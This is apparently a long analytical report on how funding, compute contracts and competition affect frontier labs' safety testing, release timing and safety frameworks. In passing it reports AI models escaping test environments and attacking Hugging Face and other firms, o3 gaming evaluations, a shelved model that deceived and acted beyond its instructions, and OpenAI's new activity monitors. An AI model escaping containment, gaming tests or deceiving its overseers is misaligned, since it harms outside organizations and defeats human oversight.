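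Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing through December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses the targets. A delayed model could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales and, later, its access to funding. The twelve-month period reduces the effect of a brief drop in sales. If revenue were otherwise level, losing a tenth of one quarter's sales would lower the annual total by only 2.5%. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but the published contract omits them, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

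Amazon's remaining $15 billion for Anthropic becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon, according to Zinner. Earlier press reports had called these commercial milestones. Delaying a model probably wouldn't cause Anthropic to miss one, but more capacity means larger bills, so these terms indirectly add to the pressure not to delay. Nvidia similarly pledged to pay OpenAI for each gigawatt OpenAI brought into use.

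An installment of funding that depended on a technical achievement would reward speed most directly. According to MITSMR Middle East's *Amazon’s $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*, The Information reported during the negotiations that $35 billion of Amazon's investment might depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching AGI. The second milestone is redacted in the published contracts, so the AGI condition remains unconfirmed.

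Amazon was free to pay early, so the conditions mainly protected it from having to buy shares it no longer wanted. But until the money arrived, OpenAI couldn't count on it and had a reason to work toward the milestone.

Investors can also ask for changes to a lab's legal form, which affects who controls it more than how fast it releases models.

### The 90-day test

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed a way for a board to find out whether it could afford to use its power to delay a launch. Before approving the launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and its employees' pay.

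If a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis for the company, it is unlikely to delay even when its safety framework requires it. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, calls the remedy "funding the pause," which means setting aside enough money to wait. The 90-day period is "a stress test, not a universal standard," and a serious safety problem could take much longer to fix.

A board that ran the test before signing a computing contract could still ask for a shorter term or a right to cancel. Once the company has reserved the capacity and promised customers a date, it can no longer avoid much of the cost of a delay.

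### Working the test for Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic announced an annual revenue rate of $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, a 90-day delay that cut revenue by a tenth would cost about $1.2 billion. By the third quarter, daily revenue had risen to $184 million, based on quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion, which raises the cost of the same delay to $1.7 billion.

Anthropic can easily cover that. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales raised about $117.6 billion before fees. (The more familiar total of $107 billion leaves out the extra shares that the banks bought.) Together these come to about $250 billion, before subtracting what Anthropic has spent since September.

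The table below shows what would happen if Anthropic lost more than a tenth of its revenue. It assumes revenue would otherwise stay at its third-quarter level and the $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 is spread evenly, or $17.4 billion per 90 days. Salaries and other costs add about $5.5 billion, based on third-quarter spending without the donation charge. The idle computing column assumes the share of capacity left unused equals the share of revenue lost.

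| Revenue lost during the delay | Lost revenue | Idle computing that Anthropic still pays for | Cash used in 90 days | Share of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $6.4bn | 3% |
| 10% | $1.7bn | $1.7bn | $8.0bn | 3% |
| 25% | $4.1bn | $4.4bn | $10.5bn | 4% |
| 50% | $8.3bn | $8.7bn | $14.7bn | 6% |
| 100% | $16.6bn | $17.4bn | $23.0bn | 9% |

The top row shows that Anthropic would use up cash even without a delay if its revenue stopped growing. The cash figures are probably somewhat too high, because Anthropic can cover some of its chip rent with Broadcom's notes.

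Delaying a model costs Anthropic the revenue it loses minus anything it saves. Idle computing isn't an additional cost, because Anthropic would owe the same computing bill if it released the model on time. Contracts that it can't cancel raise the cost of delay by preventing it from reducing that bill, so it bears the whole loss. If it could hand back a tenth of its capacity for 90 days, it would save $1.7 billion, which would offset almost all of the loss if its revenue fell by a tenth.

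That comparison assumes that research computing falls idle too. By Kahn's figures, serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so if only the computing that serves customers fell idle, Anthropic would save only about $0.25 billion by handing it back.

In practice, Anthropic might not leave much capacity idle during a delay. It was so short of computing in the third quarter that it rented $5 billion worth at high prices, and it could use freed capacity to replace some of those rentals. It also has software that assigns work to different chips and cloud providers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The fixed contracts would therefore make a delay less expensive during a shortage of computing than during a glut. But Anthropic could also use the freed chips to develop its next model. In Gan's model, extra capability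 research makes the race more dangerous, so such a delay could make one release safer while speeding up the race.

### Customers, growth and pay

The revenue lost to a delay would depend mostly on how customers respond. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than it earned in the second quarter. Most of those services probably involve existing models, so delaying a new model would breach few contracts. The greater risk is losing customers who are free to leave.

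Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum spending, in exchange for lower prices. These contracts would protect its revenue during a delay, but they could also make a delay harder if they promised a particular model by a set date.

A single delayed model could cost Anthropic as much as the table's larger losses through slower growth, even if it lost no existing business. Its revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, down from 144% in the previous quarter. If revenue would have grown 47% again, a delay that held it level for a quarter would cost about $8 billion, close to the table's 50% case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models falling behind in practical quality while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed users. This is one commentator's reading, and he also mentioned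 seasonal effects, but it suggests how a lab could lose business by waiting while a rival releases a model.

Some customers might not come back after the delay. If Anthropic permanently lost 5% of its revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, twice the cost of losing a tenth of its revenue for 90 days. Because the test covers only 90 days, it could leave out the largest part of the cost.

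A delay could also affect pay. In Sharma's example, the safety team has to argue with people whose targets depend on the launch. Employees who own shares would also lose money if a delay lowered the share price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall would cost shareholders $15 billion, about nine times the $1.7 billion in lost revenue. The fall wouldn't take any cash out of the company, but it could matter more than the lost revenue to the people making the decision.

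### Short of cash or newly funded

At the end of 2026, a delay would be expensive for Anthropic in lost revenue, but the company's reserve would allow it to survive the loss. Mowshowitz noted that even before the listing, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

If a lab had the same sales and bills as Anthropic but only $15 billion in cash, a 90-day delay that cost a tenth of its revenue would leave it with $7 billion, enough for another 78 days at the same rate. If the same delay cost half its revenue, it would have $0.3 billion left. The lab would need to raise money during the delay, while explaining to investors why its main product wasn't on sale. It would lose the same revenue as Anthropic in each case, but with less cash it could go bankrupt.

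Fixed obligations are the main concern in a decision to delay when a lab's cash would barely last through the delay and the time needed to raise more. If the cash would last several times that long, the lab can treat the delay as lost profit. Google and Meta are closer to this second position whatever the state of the funding market, because they can cover a delay with income from their other businesses.

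*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws on economic theory to list reasons why companies take too little care, and two apply especially to labs short of cash. A company struggling to survive may accept risks it would otherwise avoid. And if it has few assets, it can't pay for all the harm it causes, so it has less to lose from an accident. A large funding round should weaken both effects, although the worst AI accidents could cost more than any lab could pay.

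A lab can lose money without being short of cash, and new funding may give it more time. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on unaudited figures that Smalera collected from press reports. But its March funding round brought in up to $87 billion, excluding Amazon's conditional money, enough to cover losses at that rate for about three years. OpenAI was considering another private round in September, and Dina reported that a person familiar with the talks had told Bloomberg the money could let it delay its listing by one or two quarters.

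New funding lets a lab operate for longer before it runs out of money, but it can also lead the lab to sign larger contracts that shorten that time. In its filing, Anthropic projects that $451.6 billion of its obligations will arise before the end of 2030. They total $70.7 billion in the first year and average about $117 billion a year after that. If revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, the $250 billion reserve would run out in late 2030. That is a pessimistic case because Anthropic expects to grow, but it shows that much of the reserve already has a use. A board that wanted to fund a pause would have to set money aside for it before signing the next contract.

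## Evidence on testing time and release dates

A large cash reserve lets a lab test a model for longer, but large contracts give it a reason to finish testing sooner. Funding rounds and model releases both have public dates, so it is simple to check whether labs release models faster after they raise money.

### Releases and funding rounds since 2024

The table below lists the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced from January 2024 to March 2026, next to OpenAI's and Anthropic's venture rounds. It leaves out smaller models, most minor updates, and investments that cloud companies paid in stages.

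| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Venture rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 15) | – |
| July–Dec 2024 | o1-preview (Sept 12) | – | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 11) | OpenAI, $6.6bn (Oct 2) |
| Jan–June 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) | Anthropic, $3.5bn (Mar 3); OpenAI, up to $40bn (Mar 31) |
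| July–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) | Anthropic, $13bn (Sept 2) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | Anthropic, $30bn (Feb 12); OpenAI, $122bn (Mar 31) |

Release dates are harder to compare after March 2026 because labs began giving some of their strongest models only to selected customers or withholding them.

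The next table covers the four rounds with enough releases before and after them to compare. It shows the time between the lab's last two releases before each round and the time between its first two after it. The last column gives the same figures for Google around the same date.

| Round | Gap before | Gap after | Google, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oct 2024 | 122 days | 48 days | No earlier gap in the series |
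| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | 249 days | 186 days | 300 and 238 days |
| OpenAI, Mar 2025 | 168 days | 113 days | 104 and 93 days |
| Anthropic, Sept 2025 | 87 days | 73 days | 104 and 93 days |

In all four cases, the lab's releases came closer together after the funding round. Google's did too, although no outside investor buys into its lab. Around March 2025, the gap between releases shrank by a third at OpenAI and by about a tenth at Google, so the money may have sped up releases somewhat. But four comparisons are too few to establish that, and the results depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI offered a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version on December 5. Counting from the full version shortens the gap before the $40 billion round to 84 days, and OpenAI then seems to have slowed down after the round.

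Causation may also run the other way. Five of the six rounds came within five weeks after a new flagship from the same lab, when chance alone would produce about two. A lab with an impressive new model is well placed to raise money, and a lab that needs money has a reason to get its model out first. Any haste would then come before the round, where a before-and-after comparison would miss it. (The five-week window came from looking at the dates, so this is a reason to investigate and no more than that.)

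The bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell from a release date when testing began. A lab that releases a model every three months may have tested each one for ten weeks or ten days. Public releases also leave out unreleased models that labs use internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument untenable.

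### Reports of shortened testing

Most public information about test periods comes from employees and testers who talked to journalists. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

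OpenAI's own evaluations rated GPT-4o no higher than medium risk in any category, so the rush doesn't seem to have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. The rush also didn't follow a recent funding round, since Microsoft had made its large investment sixteen months earlier and OpenAI did not raise its next round until October. Google was a more obvious source of pressure, because its annual developer conference opened the day after the GPT-4o launch.

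TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. Part of that difference may come from what is counted as testing, because OpenAI has said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release making the model safer as well as testing it.

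OpenAI had committed to building specialized versions of its models, further trained on relevant data, to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times found that the company had done this only for older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some tests on "checkpoints," versions of a model it was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

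METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the same problem under its own name. It had "relatively little time" to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, compared with earlier OpenAI models, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tended to game its tests, and expected that it would have gotten higher scores from the model with more effort. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

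OpenAI probably decided to shorten its safety tests before it closed its $40 billion funding round. The Financial Times reported the cuts eleven days after the round, and a lab can't plan, run and shorten a test program in that time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* mentioned the report alongside OpenAI's new $300 billion valuation, and the timing suggests a link. The people involved, however, blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI, and from cheap open models such as those from China's DeepSeek.

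Labs with richer parents or owners have also published safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Late publication is weaker evidence of haste than a shortened test, because the tests may have been finished on time. Still, Google's delay suggests that a lab can be in a hurry even without outside investors.

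### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026, the New York Times reported the best-documented case of haste. Two OpenAI employees had told top executives by e-mail that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the article. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with other organizations.

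OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He conceded that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its development. His comments come from a Chinese account of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

This is stronger evidence than the earlier reports because reporters saw messages written before anyone knew what would go wrong. OpenAI's own account also partly supports the employees. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that its monitoring had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. The published accounts don't settle whether the monitoring that the employees wanted would have stopped the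 attacks.

The e-mails link the decision to a release schedule, but not to investors. OpenAI's post describes the Hugging Face incident as a development of "the past several weeks," so a warning sent months before it probably dates from the spring of 2026 or earlier. OpenAI closed its $122 billion funding round on March 31. The executives could have been thinking about investors, Anthropic, or a date they had promised to customers. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, said OpenAI had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure.

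Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. According to 杨, OpenAI had more than a dozen incidents, the most of any lab. OpenAI's higher count could mean that it had worse controls or that it searched more thoroughly for incidents.

### Models that labs held back

The clearest restriction on a release came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. It gave about fifty organizations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that defenders needed a head start. It offered the organizations up to $100 million in free use.

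Investors did not penalize Anthropic for restricting its strongest model. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which is good evidence that a lab can do this and still raise a very large sum. The restriction may not have helped, because Anthropic's revenue from its other models was growing fast over the same months. It is also unclear how much the restriction cost, since Anthropic never published an estimate of the sales it gave up.

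Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict Mythos. The model was larger than those in Anthropic's Opus line, and its price after the free credits was five times that of Opus 4.6, which suggests it was expensive to run. A general release would have taken up computing capacity that Anthropic could use for models with millions of customers. Limited access also made it harder for competitors to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and several of the organizations that received access were Anthropic's investors and suppliers. These reasons don't show that the safety reason was insincere, but Anthropic may have lost much less by restricting Mythos than it would have by withholding a model that was cheap to run and that it had plenty of chips to serve.

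OpenAI has held models back too, mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that its pre-release tests didn't cover. OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

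The Hugging Face attack led to a larger slowdown. OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Another reason for the slowdown was preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in the company's safety framework.

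OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Under the new system, detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

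The delay for customers was short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) called the pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

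Unusually, outsiders know both the original plan and why it changed, although the account of the test results comes from OpenAI. DoNews' *OpenAI被曝忽视内部安全预警致AI越界攻击* (2026) appeared two days after the cancellation, alongside headlines reporting that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion from investors. This timing suggests that a lab doesn't always hurry when it needs money.

Cancelling the release probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and the same DoNews page lists the release of GPT-6.1 Sol, from a less capable line, within days of the cancellation. DoNews gives OpenAI's annual revenue rate as $40 billion. If withholding the model for a month had cost a tenth of that month's revenue, the loss would have been about $330 million. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident could easily have cost more, both in lost customers and in the funding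 talks.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, saying the company needed time for additional safety tests. A company can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that define it) once it has published them. OpenAI released the model on August 5, roughly three weeks later than planned. Waiting was easier because OpenAI earned little directly from a model that anyone could download.

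The push to slow a release sometimes comes from outside the lab. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns. A release staggered at a government's request shouldn't count as evidence of how a lab behaves when it is free to choose.

Most of these cases and most of the reports of haste involve OpenAI. That probably reflects how much attention the company gets and how often its employees talk to reporters, as well as how it behaves. Leaks may also become rarer. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They said that staff could previously raise concerns openly and were encouraged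 to consult outside experts. If they are right, a year without reports of haste at OpenAI would be weaker evidence of careful testing than it once was.

### What else could speed up releases

Insiders name competition as the cause most often, but funding can intensify competition, so controlling for competition when estimating the effect of funding would remove part of that effect. DeepSeek is a partial exception to this link between funding and competition, because its models put pressure on the American labs without any money from those labs' investors.

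Research has also become faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews, and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent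 progress look faster than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that it had no decisive evidence. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the increase in merged code does not represent an equal increase in research.

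If research speed doubled, an improvement that used to take 180 days would take 90, so the gaps between releases could shrink a great deal without anyone becoming less careful. If the lab still tested for 30 days, testing would go from a sixth of the cycle to a third, and managers would see it as a much bigger obstacle. Funding could matter here because the AI systems that help with research need chips to run on. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That is evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a funding round pays for a bigger training run, which brings the next model sooner.

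Customers also pay for a growing share of the computing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. A lab whose sales grow that fast could speed up between funding rounds, and then raise money because it had sped up.

Automation makes the reports of shorter testing harder to interpret. If software can do two months of manual testing in two days, a lab could test for a week and still do more testing than before. OpenAI gave essentially this reply in 2025. It is reasonable for tests that consist of many separate questions, but less convincing for problems that take time to appear. OpenAI's long-running model failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had missed, and the GPT-4 tester said some of the worrying results took two months to appear.

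More frequent releases may also be smaller, and a minor update arguably needs less testing than a new generation, so shorter tests could be appropriate. However, a small change in version number can come with a large change in ability. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that they complete about half the time. This length rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cautioned against taking the twelve hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, the task length likely doubled, which is more than a minor update.

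### Records that could settle it

To separate these causes, researchers would need records that labs keep but rarely publish. For each model, they would need the date the final version was ready, the dates internal and outside testers got access, and the planned and actual release dates. They would also need the staff hours and computing used for tests, because a shorter testing period can include more work. Records of decisions would show how often someone asked for more time, the reason they gave, and whether they got it. These should include requests managers refused, since a list of delays alone would make every lab look cautious.

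Suppose a lab's average test period fell from 60 days to 20 in the year after a large funding round, while Google's fell from 60 to 40. Causes that affect both labs, such as better testing software, could explain 20 days of the lab's 40-day drop. The funding might explain the other 20. If the lab's staff hours per test had stayed the same, cheaper testing or fitting the same hours into fewer days might also explain them. With only a few labs and a few releases a year, this comparison would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

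Changes in funding that have little to do with a lab's own models would be more informative than the comparisons above. For example, OpenAI scaled back its November 2026 round after AI shares fell on the public markets. If its test periods changed soon afterwards while its models and rivals stayed much the same, money would be a more plausible cause. It would also help to know when investors agreed to a round, which can be months before the announcement, and whether any payment depended on a release.

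METR's work at Anthropic suggests that labs could let outsiders examine such records. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to hide training methods, but it applies much less to the date a safety test began.

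## How written safety commitments changed as funding grew

Labs seldom disclose when a safety test began, but they publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare what a company promised before and after it raised money. The comparison covers only wording. A company may still intend to honor a promise it has deleted, or may be willing to break a published one under pressure.

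### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied the capabilities of its models to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

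The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several smaller ways the company loosened the policy before giving up that promise. The October 2024 version allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, and removed fixed numbers from the testing rules. A footnote let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model, saying that theft by insiders added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

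The major change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, which separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It told Business Insider more bluntly, according to Firstpost, that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of models that outpaced its safety measures.

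Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause.

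Neither promise covers a race in which a less careful rival is close behind. A delay would probably lose the most customers in such a race, and this is also when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts safety the most. The gap already has some practical importance, because Anthropic stated in its November 2026 prospectus that, based on what it expects from future models, it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

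### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate." Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible."

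Ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite a threshold but a weak reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had already handled uncertain cases by applying the stricter safeguards. It also said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. The third reason is stronger, because if nobody can build the required safeguards, the old promise could have meant stopping indefinitely. But that also means Anthropic removed the promise at about the point where keeping it might have become expensive.

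Anthropic makes a fourth argument in the policy itself, that a lone pause could make the world less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, one lab nearly halting makes a catastrophe less likely. But Gan's three labs are equally careful, whereas Anthropic assumes that the lab that pauses is more careful than the others. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals.

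According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but those observers could still be right. A promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders little assurance, even if the company warned them that it might change.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

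OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards, and to further develop only those it rated high or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too.

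OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework says the company may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause drew headlines such as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), which left out the conditions listed in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase it. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

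The duty to announce has some value because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI uses the clause. The other conditions are weaker. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and it would need few safeguards to exceed those of a rival that has almost none.

Reactions to the rest of the rewrite were mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, praised its clearer structure and its coverage of AI systems that act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But OpenAI mostly didn't state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the commentator concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

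In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That summer, expert reviewers were still criticizing the clause about rivals.

The August 2026 slowdown at OpenAI was a serious test of its Preparedness Framework, which calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI kept a significant number of the model's workloads paused but let some training continue under new security and monitoring rules. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those rules were the required safeguards, but it was writing them while the model was in training, and it decided for itself that they were adequate. It also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness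 Framework" and promised to revise the framework.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google began with a softer promise than Anthropic's. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that a response plan might involve a hold. By September, the response-plan section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) didn't mention a hold.

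Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still bars the public release of a model that reaches a danger threshold until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, however, Google requires deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development." Reviewers may also consider other models already on the market. If those are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low."

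Reasoning from marginal risk can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose one reckless lab's model creates a 4% yearly chance of a disaster, and each of four other labs would add one percentage point by relaxing its own safeguards. Each can truthfully call its own addition small. If all four relax, the total risk doubles to 8%. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the added risks don't overlap.)

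In its first framework, Meta wrote that if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" in an accompanying table. The April 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps most of that sentence, including the measures, but drops the words about stopping development. The measures could still include a halt, so the deletion alone doesn't prove much. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous."

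xAI had less to retract. In August 2025, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. At the end of that year, the day before California's law on frontier AI took effect, xAI (2025) published a framework that it said complied with the law. The June 2026 version, from xAI (2026), also follows the safety chapter of an EU code of practice.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Commitment in mid-2026 |
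|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI | No further development above "high" risk | Safeguards at set capability levels, adjustable if a rival releases without them |
| Google | Hold, or add protocols, if safeguards aren't ready | Internal approval before release, which may take rivals' safeguards into account |
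| Meta | "Stop development" and apply listed measures | Apply listed measures |
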